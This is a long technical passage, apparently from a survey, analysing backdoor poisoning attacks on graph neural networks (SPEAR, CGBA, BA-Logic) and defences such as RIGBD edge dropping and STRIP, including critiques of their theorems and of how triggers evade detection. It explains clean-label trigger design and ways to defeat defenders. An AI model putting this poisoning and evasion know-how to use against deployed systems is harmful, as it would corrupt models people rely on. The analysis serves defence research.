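| Added nodes and edges | GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | ERBA, ECGBA, BA-Logic |
| Changed features | NFTA, SPEAR | two attacks, both called CGBA |

ERBA attaches random subgraphs, and ECGBA attaches a single generated node. BA-Logic comes from *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (March 2026). Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first CGBA in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, and Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced the second in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. NFTA also adjusts edges to keep neighbours similar, so it is not a pure feature attack. Sun and Dai's semantic attack on whole graphs already combined correct labels with a trigger that adds no edges.

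### How altered features reach the prediction

In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan and Chen (2026) tested GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR. Only SPEAR uses a feature trigger. It ranks features by their importance across the whole graph and writes trigger values into the chosen ones. In these tests it changed 2% of the features, with a minimum of five, which is about 29 features on Cora, 10 on PubMed and Flickr, and 5 of the 128 on OGB-arxiv. The attacker also relabelled the poisoned nodes.

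Against an undefended GCN, SPEAR had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.27% on Cora, 92.84% on PubMed, 100% on Flickr and 96.56% on OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points.

Pan and Chen explain the route to the prediction with a simplified GNN that has no non-linear functions. After $l$ layers, the representation $h_v$ of node $v$ is a weighted sum of the features of all nodes within reach. An attack shifts it by

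$$\Delta h_v = \sum_u (\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu})\, x_u + \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\, \Delta x_u$$

Here $\pi_{vu}$ and $\pi'_{vu}$ are the weights of node $u$ before and after the attack, $x_u$ is its original feature vector, and $\Delta x_u$ is the attacker's change to it. The first sum comes from changed edges and the second from changed features. If the attack changes only features, the first sum is zero. If it changes only the features of node $v$, the shift is $\pi_{vv}\,\Delta x_v$. The trigger then acts through the self-loop that a GCN adds to every node, and through paths that lead to a neighbour and back.

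The direction of the shift also matters. Pan and Chen show that a small shift helps the attacker only if it raises the target class's score by more than the average rise over all classes, with each class weighted by the probability the model currently gives it.

Suppose a node has four neighbours that have four neighbours each. In a two-layer GCN without non-linear functions, the weight $\pi_{vv}$ of the node's own features is 0.20. If the attacker instead attaches one trigger node with no other edges, the trigger node's features have a weight of about 0.19. Editing the node's own features is therefore roughly as powerful as attaching one trigger node.

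The toy model from earlier shows the same result once it includes the node's own features. With four clean neighbours at −1 and the node's own contribution changed from −1 to +9, the mean is $(-4+9)/5 = +1$, and the attack succeeds. No edge carries the trigger, so a defender who cuts edges can only remove clean neighbours. Removing two of them raises the mean to $(-2+9)/3 \approx +2.33$.

Prune left SPEAR's attack success rate above 95% on all four graphs. On OGB-arxiv it rose from 96.56% to 98.91%, as the toy model predicts. Random edge dropping has the same problem.

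A trigger without edges can still be conspicuous. On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity between a node and its neighbourhood was 0.81 for clean nodes but 0.09 for SPEAR's poisoned nodes. Changing 5 of 128 features can lower the similarity this much only if the new values dominate the feature vector. If the five changed features add nothing to the dot product with the neighbourhood, their combined norm must be more than nine times that of the other 123. On Flickr, the similarity fell only from 0.32 to 0.31, so the trigger was much less conspicuous there.

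### Why correct labels make a backdoor harder to learn

During training, the cross-entropy loss pushes up the score of a node's labelled class with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that class. If an attacker relabels a robotics paper as "databases" and attaches a trigger, a model that has learned the real topics gives "databases" a probability of perhaps 0.02, so the push is 0.98. Many correctly labelled robotics papers use the same words as this one, which prevents the model from strongly linking those words to "databases", so it mainly learns to link the trigger to that label.

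Now suppose the attacker attaches the trigger to a real databases paper and leaves the label unchanged. The model already gives "databases" a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. The paper's own words and citations account for the label, so the model learns little from the trigger. Xing and colleagues give the same explanation for node classification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, find this effect for whole graphs, where the normal structures of the target class overshadow the trigger.

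An attacker who can set labels may use any node in the graph, but a clean-label attacker has fewer to choose from. In the data that Xing and colleagues used, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed each have only 20 labelled training nodes per class.

The BA-Logic paper measured how much correct labels weaken older attacks. Its converted versions, marked with the suffix -C, poison only labelled nodes of the target class. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, UGBA-C had an ASR of 15.29%, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported 96.95% for the original UGBA with ten relabelled nodes. The experiments differ in other ways, but 15.29% is no higher than the 16% to 18% that three attacks achieved on Cora after Prune and label removal had disabled them.

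Adding poisoned nodes strengthened the attacks at first, but the gains leveled off. On PubMed, UGBA-C reached 71.1% with 100 poisoned nodes and 71.5% with 300. DPGBA-C stayed at about 64% and GTA-C at about 38%.

### Two feature attacks with correct labels

Xing and colleagues try to make the trigger easy to learn by taking it from the target class. Their attacker finds the target-class node with the most neighbours, picks its largest feature values, and copies them into the same positions in other target-class nodes. At test time, the attacker writes the same values into the node under attack. These values occur naturally in the data and are already associated with the target class. However, this way of choosing values doesn't work when features are only zeros and ones, because all the largest values are equal.

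Xia and colleagues choose the poisoned nodes more carefully. They train a surrogate GCN and look for target-class nodes to which it assigns a low probability $p$ of being in that class, with a penalty for nodes that have many neighbours. Low-probability nodes give a larger push in training. A target-class node with $p = 0.4$ gives a push of 0.6, twelve times that of a node with $p = 0.95$.

The attack then uses GraphLIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature matters to a prediction, and overwrites the features that matter most on average across the poisoned nodes. This probably helps both by putting the trigger where the model is sensitive and by erasing some of the genuine evidence for the label. A small network generates the trigger values, which are the same for every node. It is trained to raise the surrogate model's confidence in the target class, with two penalties that keep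 each poisoned node similar to its neighbours and to its original features.

Both attacks have high published success rates. Xing and colleagues report average attack success rates of 87.8%, 98.9%, 89.1% and 98.5% on four graphs at a poisoning rate of 4%. If that rate is a share of the training nodes, the attack poisons five or six of the 20 labelled target-class nodes on Cora. Xia and colleagues report a success rate of 96.94% on PubMed at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 100% against GraphSAGE with clean accuracy falling by at most 0.5%.

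Part of this success may come from evasion rather than a backdoor. Xia and colleagues optimise their trigger against a surrogate trained on clean data, and Xing and colleagues copy real features of the target class. Either trigger could mislead a model trained without any poisoned nodes, as DPGBA's triggers sometimes do.

### BA-Logic: measuring what the model relies on

BA-Logic keeps the labels correct and also leaves existing nodes untouched. It starts from a measurement called the important rate of triggers (IRT), which is the share of trigger nodes among the three nodes that GNNExplainer identifies as most important to the prediction for a poisoned node. On Cora, the IRT was 12.3% for ERBA, 21.0% for GTA-C, 33.8% for DPGBA-C and 42.4% for UGBA-C. Ranking the four attacks by ASR gives the same order.

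That agreement alone proves little, because any trigger that controls predictions will look important. The measurements also cover only correctly labelled versions of the attacks, so they do not show how much importance the same triggers gain from false labels.

The paper adds a theorem that bounds the probability of a successful attack on node $v$:

$$P\big(f(v) = y_t\big) \le 2d \, \exp\left(-\frac{\deg(v)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_t - \mu_v \rVert^2}{2\,d\,S^2}\right)$$

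Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ the largest feature value, and $\gamma$ the IRT. The vectors $\mu_t$ and $\mu_v$ are the average features of the target class and of the node's own class. A more important trigger raises the bound, as the researchers intend, but their proof replaces $\gamma$ with the share of trigger nodes among the node's neighbours, and that share doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

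The bound is also too loose to explain the failures. PubMed has 500 features. If the two class averages differ by a tenth of $S$ in every feature, the bound stays above 100% until a node has about 1,400 neighbours, even with $\gamma = 0$. The experiments support the method much better than the theorem does.

### BA-Logic's objective

The attacker first selects labelled target-class nodes with the highest score

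$$U(v) = \big(1 - p_t(v)\big) - \sum_c p_c(v) \log p_c(v)$$

where $p_c(v)$ is the probability of class $c$ that a clean GCN gives node $v$, and $p_t(v)$ is that of the target class. The first part favours nodes that the GCN does not recognise as members of the target class, as in the attack by Xia and colleagues. The second part is the entropy, which is high when the GCN is undecided among all the classes. Suppose there are three classes. A node with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 1.68 if the target class comes first. A node that the GCN confidently puts in the wrong class, with 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, scores 1.34. BA-Logic thus prefers nodes with weak evidence for any class, where the trigger has little to compete with.

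A trigger generator then reads the features of each node and produces up to three trigger nodes with their features and edges. To train it, the attacker needs a measure of importance that is quick to calculate. GNNExplainer has to solve an optimisation problem for each explanation, so BA-Logic uses the gradient

$$I(v, j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_t(v)}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert_2$$

which measures how strongly a small change in the features of node $j$ affects the target-class score $y_t(v)$ of node $v$. The importance loss compares the trigger nodes with the clean nodes around $v$:

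$$L_A = \sum_{v} \max\left(0,\; \tau - \Big[\sum_{j \in g_v} I(v,j) - \sum_{j \in N(v)} I(v,j)\Big]\right)$$

$N(v)$ contains the clean nodes that can influence the prediction for $v$. The loss is zero once the total importance of the trigger nodes exceeds that of the clean nodes by the margin $\tau$. Without a margin, the generator could raise the gradients without limit and ruin the model. The researchers set $\tau$ to 32 on Cora and PubMed and to 72 on OGB-arxiv, where the trigger has more neighbours to outweigh.

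The full problem has the same two levels as UGBA's:

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{v \in V} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big) + L_U + \lambda L_A$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(v, g_v)),\, y_v\big) \right]$$

$L_U$ rewards similarity along the trigger edges, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the importance loss. In the inner problem, the poisoned nodes $V_P$ keep their true labels $y_v$, unlike in UGBA.

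The attacker cannot set the victim's weights, so the victim must learn to rely on the trigger through ordinary training. BA-Logic simulates this with the same alternating updates as UGBA, which hold the surrogate's weights constant while updating the generator. With the weights fixed, the gradient $I(v,j)$ in a purely linear model would not depend on the trigger's features, and $L_A$ could change only the trigger's edges. $L_A$ must therefore shape the features through the model's non-linear parts. $L_A$ does seem to matter in practice, because removing it greatly lowered the ASR on both PubMed and OGB-arxiv.

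### Attack success with correct labels

These are the ASRs against a GCN:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 18.22% | 22.18% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| ECGBA | 34.77% | 37.46% | 39.47% | 25.56% |
| GTA-C | 32.45% | 38.84% | 48.12% | 37.16% |
| DPGBA-C | 59.55% | 64.19% | 69.66% | 58.96% |
| UGBA-C | 68.32% | 71.24% | 66.49% | 69.71% |
| BA-Logic | 98.52% | 96.75% | 99.98% | 98.04% |

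ERBA's figures for Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are close to the rates that Dai and colleagues measured for disabled attacks, so its random triggers probably had no effect. BA-Logic lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on every graph. It reached an ASR of 87.07% on a product network of 2.4 million nodes after 28 minutes of training.

BA-Logic's advantage comes mainly from its triggers. When the other attacks used BA-Logic's node selection, ECGBA improved from about 35% to 57% on Cora, but UGBA-C hardly changed.

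The attacks in the table were large. They used 100 poisoned nodes on Cora and PubMed and 200 on the other two graphs. Cora has 2,708 nodes in seven classes, and the researchers set half of them aside for testing. An average class then has about 190 training nodes, even if all of them have labels, so the attacker altered the surroundings of roughly half the class. With smaller budgets, BA-Logic did less well but stayed far ahead:

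| Poisoned nodes on Cora | UGBA-C | DPGBA-C | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.29% | 17.87% | 65.16% |
| 20 | 51.26% | 45.43% | 87.13% |
| 50 | 63.23% | 51.15% | 96.05% |

The researchers also built four defences that discourage a model from depending too heavily on a few nodes. One, for example, trains many different GNNs and combines their answers. BA-Logic's ASR stayed between 79% and 96% on all four graphs. On Cora, the defended models correctly classified only 70% to 76% of clean nodes, down from 84% without an attack.

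Neither CGBA attack appears in these comparisons. The paper cites both but argues that changing existing nodes' features is often impractical. It tests the explainability-based attack of Xu and colleagues, but replaces its feature trigger with a random subgraph. Its claim that earlier attacks fail with correct labels is therefore based only on tests of triggers made of added nodes. The published ASRs of the two CGBA attacks overlap with BA-Logic's, so ranking them would require a test on the same graphs with the same number of poisoned nodes.

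### What the attacker must control

BA-Logic's inventors defend it partly on grounds of realism. They argue that social networks keep the labels of fake accounts in protected internal systems that outsiders cannot change. They also argue that an attacker can easily register new accounts and connect them to other users, but can hardly edit someone else's profile. Zhang and colleagues focus on added nodes for the same reason. By these criteria, SPEAR needs the most access, because it requires both false labels and edited features. The CGBA attacks need edited features, GTA and its successors need false labels, and BA-Logic needs neither.

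The argument about labels has two weaknesses. First, Dai and colleagues point out that many labels come from users' reports, which an attacker can falsify. Second, an attacker who cannot change the labels may not be able to read them either. BA-Logic needs to read them because it trains its surrogate on the labels and poisons only nodes that the operator has labelled as the target class. The researchers note that anyone can collect much of the data on a site like Twitter, but that applies to profiles and connections more than to the operator's own labels.

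How hard it is to edit a node's features depends on who owns the node. A fraudster can make their own account pass as legitimate by putting a feature trigger in its profile, without helper accounts. To plant the backdoor, they could run a few honest accounts with the same trigger and wait for the operator to label them legitimate. This clean-label feature attack would need no special access, but the attacker could no longer pick the most useful training nodes from the whole graph. To make a stranger's account look fraudulent with a feature trigger, the attacker would have to change the stranger's profile, so adding nodes is easier.

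Attackers who add nodes also face a limit, because some connections need the other party's consent. Anyone can cite a paper or send a small payment, but a friendship link requires the other user to accept the request.

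## Prediction variance under random edge dropping

An attack that adds nodes to a graph depends on its trigger edges. If the defender cuts them, the poisoned node loses the neighbour that made the model assign it to the target class, so its prediction should change sharply. Zhang and colleagues built RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense) on this idea. The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor, then cuts edges and measures how much the prediction for each labelled node changes. The defender treats large changes as a sign that a node may be poisoned.

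UGBA and DPGBA evade Prune and OD by making their triggers' features look normal. Dropping edges instead tests the trigger's effect on the prediction, and the attack can't work without that effect.

The method also assumes that dropping a clean edge changes predictions less than dropping a trigger edge. A backdoored model has to classify ordinary nodes correctly, or its owner would notice the attack. In a citation graph, an ordinary paper usually has several citations that indicate the same topic, so losing one should make little difference.

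### Removing one edge at a time

The simplest version of the test deletes one of a node's edges, runs the model again and compares the two predictions, then restores the edge and repeats this for the next one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OGB-arxiv with a two-layer GCN and 565 poisoned nodes carrying DPGBA triggers. Removing a trigger edge changed predictions far more than removing a clean edge, even though DPGBA's triggers evade outlier detection.

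This test is slow on dense graphs. For a GCN with $L$ layers, $N$ nodes, $M$ features and an average degree of $d$, the running time grows as

$$O\big(L\,N\,d^{L}\,M\,(d+M)\big)$$

Each node has about $d$ edges to try removing. After each removal, the model recalculates the representations of about $d^{L-1}$ nodes in every layer. Each recalculation adds up $d$ vectors of length $M$ and multiplies the result by an $M \times M$ weight matrix, which accounts for the factor $M(d+M)$. For a two-layer model, a graph with ten times the average degree therefore needs at least a hundred times the computation.

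An attacker can also defeat the test with one extra edge. When two edges joined the trigger to the poisoned node, removing one of them usually changed the prediction no more than removing a clean edge did. In the earlier toy model, a node with four clean neighbours at −1 and two trigger nodes at +9 has a mean of 2.33. Removing one trigger node lowers the mean only to +1, so the node stays in the target class.

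The defender could remove edges in pairs, but a node with 14 neighbours has 91 pairs of edges, and the attacker could respond with a third trigger edge.

### Random dropping and the score

RIGBD removes many edges at once. In each run, every edge in the graph disappears with probability $\beta$, the drop ratio, independently of the others. The defender makes $K$ such graphs from the original and runs the model on each. The score of node $i$ is

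$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i,\, p_i^k\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction on the full graph and $p_i^k$ is the prediction in run $k$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues call $p_i$ the prediction logits. Logits are normally the raw scores before the softmax function, but the KL divergence applies to probabilities, so $p_i$ and $p_i^k$ must be softmax outputs.

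Despite its name, the prediction variance $s(i)$ is a sum over runs, not a variance in the statistical sense. Doubling $K$ therefore roughly doubles every score, so a cut-off that suits one value of $K$ won't suit another.

The KL divergence also depends on how confident the original prediction was. With two classes, the divergence is 4.50 if a node's probability of being in the target class falls from 0.99 to 0.01, but only 0.02 if it falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Both nodes change class, but the first change counts more than 200 times as much. This helps the defender when the trigger produces confident predictions, because ordinary papers on the border between two topics can switch back and forth and still have low prediction variance.

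One run tests every node in the graph, so the running time falls to $O(K L N M (d+M))$. On OGB-arxiv, removing edges one at a time took 42.56 seconds and random dropping took 0.09 seconds, a ratio of about 470. The formulas give a ratio of $d^L/K$. With an average degree of about 14 and two layers, that is about 190 for a single run and less for more runs. Some of the remaining difference may come from nodes with many more edges than average. Graphics cards also handle one large calculation faster than many small ones.

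Random dropping can also help the defender detect triggers with two edges. With $\beta = 0.5$, a quarter of the runs drop both edges, and the defender doesn't need to know which edges belong together.

The voting defence that Zhang, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2020 for whole-graph classification also removes parts of each graph at random. But it keeps only the most common label across runs, while RIGBD uses disagreement between runs as evidence that a node is poisoned.

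### The toy node

The toy model becomes a two-class classifier if the probability of the target class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the mean over the node's neighbours. With four clean neighbours at −1 and a trigger node at +9, the mean is +1 and the probability is 0.73. Without the trigger, the mean is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.46. A clean node with four neighbours at −1 has a mean of −1 whichever of them remain after edge dropping, so its score is 0.

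Real neighbours differ from one another. If a clean node's neighbours contribute −3, −1, −1 and +1, the mean is again −1. Removing the neighbour at −3 gives a divergence of 0.05, and removing the one at +1 gives 0.04. Each is about a tenth of the divergence from removing the trigger.

Random dropping usually removes several edges from a node in the same run. The possible outcomes for the poisoned toy node are:

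| Clean neighbours left | Mean with the trigger | KL | Mean without the trigger | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | +1.50 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | +2.33 | 0.14 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | +4.00 | 0.51 | −1 | 0.46 |
| 0 | +9.00 | 1.84 | none | see below |

The largest change comes from a run that keeps the trigger and drops all the clean neighbours. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average divergence per run is about 0.37, and about two fifths of it comes from runs that keep the trigger. The score therefore responds to any strong disagreement among a node's neighbours as well as to the loss of the trigger. A clean node with one very unusual neighbour could have a high score for the same reason.

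In the toy example, the trigger only narrowly determines the prediction at first, so losing clean neighbours can raise the model's confidence. When a stronger trigger already pushes the probability close to 1, losing clean neighbours changes almost nothing, and the score comes almost entirely from runs that remove the trigger. Each of those runs adds about 1.31, the negative logarithm of 0.27.

### Why the detector omits each node's own features

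The detector in RIGBD leaves out the self-loops through which a GCN uses a node's own features:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,A\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Self-loops would be a problem because random dropping never removes them. Each time a node lost neighbours, its own features would gain weight, and its prediction could drift even without a trigger. Suppose a clean node contributes +3 itself and has four neighbours at −1. With a self-loop, its mean is $(3-4)/5 = -0.2$. If two neighbours are dropped, the mean rises to $(3-2)/3 = +0.33$, and the node changes class. Without the self-loop, the mean is −1 in both cases.

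Self-loops can also make a trigger harder to detect. If the poisoned toy node contributes −1 itself, the mean with the trigger is +0.67 instead of +1. Dropping the trigger then produces a divergence of 0.33 instead of 0.46.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the detector loses little by ignoring a node's own features. An attacker designs triggers to work on many different nodes, so a trigger that remains after edge dropping should still succeed without those features. The features matter for accurate classification, but the detector only has to find suspicious nodes, and the defender can then train any kind of GNN as the final classifier.

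This reasoning works for a single layer, but in a two-layer network a node's features can travel to a neighbour and back. In the earlier example of a node with four neighbours that have four neighbours each, the node's own features have a weight of 0.20 in its prediction with self-loops and 0.25 without them. The weight is higher without self-loops because the model then uses only paths of exactly two steps, and one in four of these leads back to the starting node.

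Random dropping also makes the return path, from a node to a neighbor and back, more important because it needs only one edge to survive, while any other two-step path needs two. If each layer takes a plain average and $\beta$ is 0.5, the weight of the node's own features rises from 0.25 to about 0.47. If the code follows the published formula in both layers, leaving out self-loops does not prevent the drift.

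Suppose a trigger is a single node whose only edge leads to the poisoned node. In exactly two steps, the trigger's features can reach the poisoned node's other neighbours but not the poisoned node itself. A two-layer detector that follows the formula could not use those features to classify the poisoned node, so dropping the trigger edge would change its prediction for that node little.

A larger trigger avoids this problem if its nodes are connected to each other, because the second trigger node's features reach the poisoned node through the first. But Yang and colleagues observe that on PubMed, SBA and GTA tend to produce disconnected triggers, in which only one node interacts with the poisoned node. The code may handle such cases differently from the formula, for example by keeping a self-loop in one of the layers.

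### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues support the score with three theorems. The first two assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class, that the features are independent of one another, and that none exceeds a bound $B$ in size.

Theorem 1 concerns a clean node in a single layer without self-loops. Its claim is that random dropping does not change the expected output of the layer before the non-linear function:

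$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_i^k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h_i\big]$$

The proof argues that dropping edges shrinks the sum over neighbours and the node's degree by the same factor, $1-\beta$, so the two effects cancel. To show this, it replaces the random degree after dropping with its expected value. This step is an approximation, because the average of a ratio is not generally equal to the ratio of the averages.

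For a plain average over neighbours, the conclusion still holds as long as at least one neighbour remains, because the mean of a random subset equals the full mean on average. With the square-root weights of a GCN, it holds only approximately. For example, if the node and its neighbours all have degree 4 and every feature is the same, the expected output at $\beta = 0.5$ is about 96% of the original. The error in the proof therefore makes little practical difference.

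A bigger limitation of the theorem is that it can't explain why poisoned nodes would score higher, because the same cancellation applies to them. The poisoned toy node starts with a mean of +1, and its average mean over all runs in which at least one neighbour survives is also exactly +1. It differs from the clean toy node in spread, because its mean ranges from −1 to +9 while the clean node's mean never changes.

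Theorem 2 does deal with spread. It limits the probability that a clean node's output after dropping lies farther than $t$ from the expected output without dropping:

$$P\Big(\big\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i] \big\rVert_2 \ge t\Big) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{\deg(i)_k\, t^2}{2\,\rho^2(W)\,B^2 M}\right)$$

Here $\deg(i)_k$ is the node's degree in run $k$, and $\rho(W)$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The right-hand side falls as the degree rises, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that predictions vary less for clean nodes with many neighbours, which should make the method work especially well on dense graphs.

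At ordinary degrees, the bound gives no information. OGB-arxiv has 128 features. With five surviving neighbours and the other constants set to 1, the bound is

$$2 \times 128 \times \exp\left(-\frac{5}{2 \times 128}\right) \approx 251$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 251 gives no information. With these constants, the bound falls below 1 only when a node has about 1,420 surviving neighbours. A larger distance $t$ doesn't help much. A vector of 128 features, each at most 1 in size, can be at most 11.3 long, and with $t = 11.3$ the bound for five neighbours is still about 21. BA-Logic's theorem has the same form and weakness.

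Even a tight version of the bound would not quite apply to the score. The bound compares the output with an average over all graphs that the assumptions allow, but the score compares a node's new prediction with its original one. The theorem also covers only one layer. Its general point is sound, since an average over many similar neighbours varies less than an average over a few.

More clean neighbours also weaken a trigger, so a high degree does not help only the defender. If the attack fails on a training node, removing the trigger will probably change the node's prediction less.

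By Theorem 3, if each run removes the trigger edge with probability $\beta$, the expected number of removals in $K$ runs is $K\beta$. This expectation does not measure how many poisoned nodes will escape detection. With $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the expected number of removals is one, but the trigger edge survives all ten runs with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces that probability to about 0.1%.

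None of the theorems proves that clean and poisoned nodes have different scores. The scores differ only if the trained classifier's predictions change a lot when a node loses a trigger and little when it loses ordinary neighbours, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Nodes that never lose the trigger

The detector ignores a node's own features, so it would have nothing to base a prediction on if a run dropped all of the node's edges. When this happens, Zhang and colleagues have the defender restore all of those edges for that run.

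The rule makes a poisoned node harder to detect if its only neighbour is the trigger. The edge between them is either kept or immediately restored, so the node stays connected to the trigger in every run. Its score can then rise only through changes farther away, such as the loss of an edge inside the trigger.

A node with $c$ clean neighbours and one trigger edge loses the trigger only if that edge disappears and at least one clean edge survives. The probability of this in each run is

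$$\beta\,\big(1-\beta^{c}\big)$$

The expected number of removals is therefore $K\beta(1-\beta^c)$, which is always lower than the $K\beta$ of Theorem 3. The probabilities per run are:

| Clean neighbours | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 55% |

A higher drop ratio is not always better. For a node with one clean neighbour, removing 90% of edges exposes the trigger no more often than removing 10%, because most runs at 90% remove both edges and the rule restores them. A drop ratio of 0.5 is best for such a node, but it removes the trigger in only one run in four.

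Attackers often choose nodes with few neighbours, as in UGBA's selection step. On a sparse graph such as Cora, splitting off the test nodes also removes some of the training nodes' edges, so a poisoned node that had one clean neighbour in the full graph may have none in the training graph.

The defender could treat an isolated node as a separate outcome instead of restoring its edges, for example by using the average class frequencies as its prediction. The prediction for a poisoned node whose only neighbour is the trigger would then change when that edge is dropped. But the same would happen to every clean node with a single neighbour, and sparse citation graphs contain many of those.

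### Scores on Cora and Texas

Zhang and colleagues also measured the scores of clean nodes with few neighbours in Cora and in Texas, a small heterophilic graph of linked university web pages. These nodes are the most likely false alarms, because losing one of two neighbours can change an average considerably.

| Graph | Clean nodes with few neighbours | Poisoned nodes | Poisoned score divided by highest clean score |
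|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.51 to 0.66 | 12.70 | 19 |
| Texas | 0.65 to 1.48 | 4.10 | 2.8 |

The Cora range covers clean nodes with one, two and three neighbours. Their scores are low and close together, which is better evidence for the method than Theorem 2. The result for nodes with one neighbour also shows that the toy model is incomplete. The restoration rule prevents such a node from losing its neighbour, so its score would be zero in a single-layer model. Its actual score must come from the second layer, where the neighbour gains and loses neighbours of its own.

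The gap is much smaller on Texas. On a homophilic graph, a paper's neighbours mostly point to one topic, so a random half of them gives about the same prediction as the whole set. On a heterophilic graph, the neighbours can point to several classes, so the prediction for a clean node depends more on which neighbours remain. Higher clean scores explain only part of the narrower gap, because the score of 4.10 for poisoned nodes is also only about a third of the Cora figure.

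These summary figures don't show how much the two groups overlap, which determines how well a cut-off separates them. A few clean nodes with very high scores would barely affect an average over hundreds, but the defender would still have to deal with them. A high average for the other poisoned nodes could also obscure those that never lose their trigger. Yang and colleagues say that edge dropping often fails to generalise across trigger designs and attack strengths, so the 19-fold gap on Cora is unlikely to be typical.

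### STRIP and unusually stable predictions

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a well-known defence for image classifiers, relies on the opposite sign. It blends each incoming image with other images and flags it if the prediction changes too little. A clean image's prediction should vary with the images added, while an image containing the trigger should stay in the target class.

Gao and colleagues' main example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The trigger is a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and the target class is 7. With 600 poisoned images among 50,000, the model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and put 99.86% of triggered ones in class 7. When Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with other digits, the predicted class varied, but when they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blending, the model classified every blend as 7.

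In the full method, the defender blends each incoming image with $N$ others, typically 100, and calculates the average entropy of the predictions:

$$\mathbb{H} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} y_{n,c} \log_2 y_{n,c}$$

where $y_{n,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ for the $n$-th blended copy. Low entropy suggests a trigger. The defender chooses the cut-off from clean images alone, for example so that it wrongly flags 1% of them. At that setting, the method missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger. It missed none in tests with a heart-shaped trigger on MNIST, two triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs.

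Gao and colleagues describe the entropy as a measure of how much the predicted classes vary, but the formula measures the model's uncertainty about each copy separately. If a model assigned every copy to a different class with complete confidence, the entropy would be zero and the defender would flag the image, even though the predictions were unstable. This probably matters little in practice, because a blend of two digits usually leaves the model uncertain. RIGBD's score doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each new prediction with the original one.

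The two defences rely on opposite warning signs because blending and edge dropping destroy different things. Blending damages an image's ordinary content but leaves enough of the trigger for the model to recognise, whereas edge dropping often removes the whole trigger and leaves enough ordinary neighbours to restore the original class. Gao and colleagues suggest adapting their method to text by replacing random words, because the trigger would usually survive. The more likely a random change is to remove the trigger, the less reliable stability is as a warning sign and the more useful instability becomes.

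If a strong trigger has so many edges that at least one survives nearly every run of RIGBD's random edge dropping, the poisoned node's prediction will hardly change. It may even vary less than the predictions for clean nodes, so a defender who checks only for high variance will miss the node.

STRIP depends on the trigger working on almost any input, so an attacker can evade it by training the model to respond to the trigger only on images from certain classes. In a test on CIFAR-10, such a trigger succeeded on 98.20% of images from the seven chosen classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears to be ineffective against these triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images. Edge dropping doesn't require triggered examples, because it tests only whether a node's prediction changes when its own trigger disappears. It can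 therefore still detect a trigger tailored to a single node.

Edge dropping requires a trigger that it can remove. The SPEAR attack writes its trigger into a node's own features, so there is no trigger edge to drop. Pan, Chen and colleagues repeated the one-edge-at-a-time test on SPEAR and could not distinguish the changes for poisoned nodes from those for clean ones. A feature trigger survives edge dropping much as the square on the digit survives blending, so by STRIP's logic, one could look for unusually stable nodes instead. But clean nodes on a homophilic graph are already stable when they lose an edge, so poisoned nodes would be hard to distinguish by their stability.

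## Selecting suspected nodes and training a repaired model

After ranking the labelled nodes from highest to lowest prediction variance, the defender still has to decide where the poisoned nodes end. A fixed cut-off would not transfer between graphs, and the defender has no known poisoned nodes to calibrate it with. RIGBD instead uses the training labels, because all the poisoned nodes in the attacks it was built to stop carry the label of one target class.

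### The selection rule

Zhang and colleagues sort the labelled nodes by score, highest first, and take the label of the top node as the target class. They then go down the list and stop when two nodes in a row have other labels. Suppose the ten highest-scoring papers in a citation graph look like this. The defender does not know the last column.

| Rank | Label | Decision | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
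| 1 | databases | suspect; sets the target class | poisoned |
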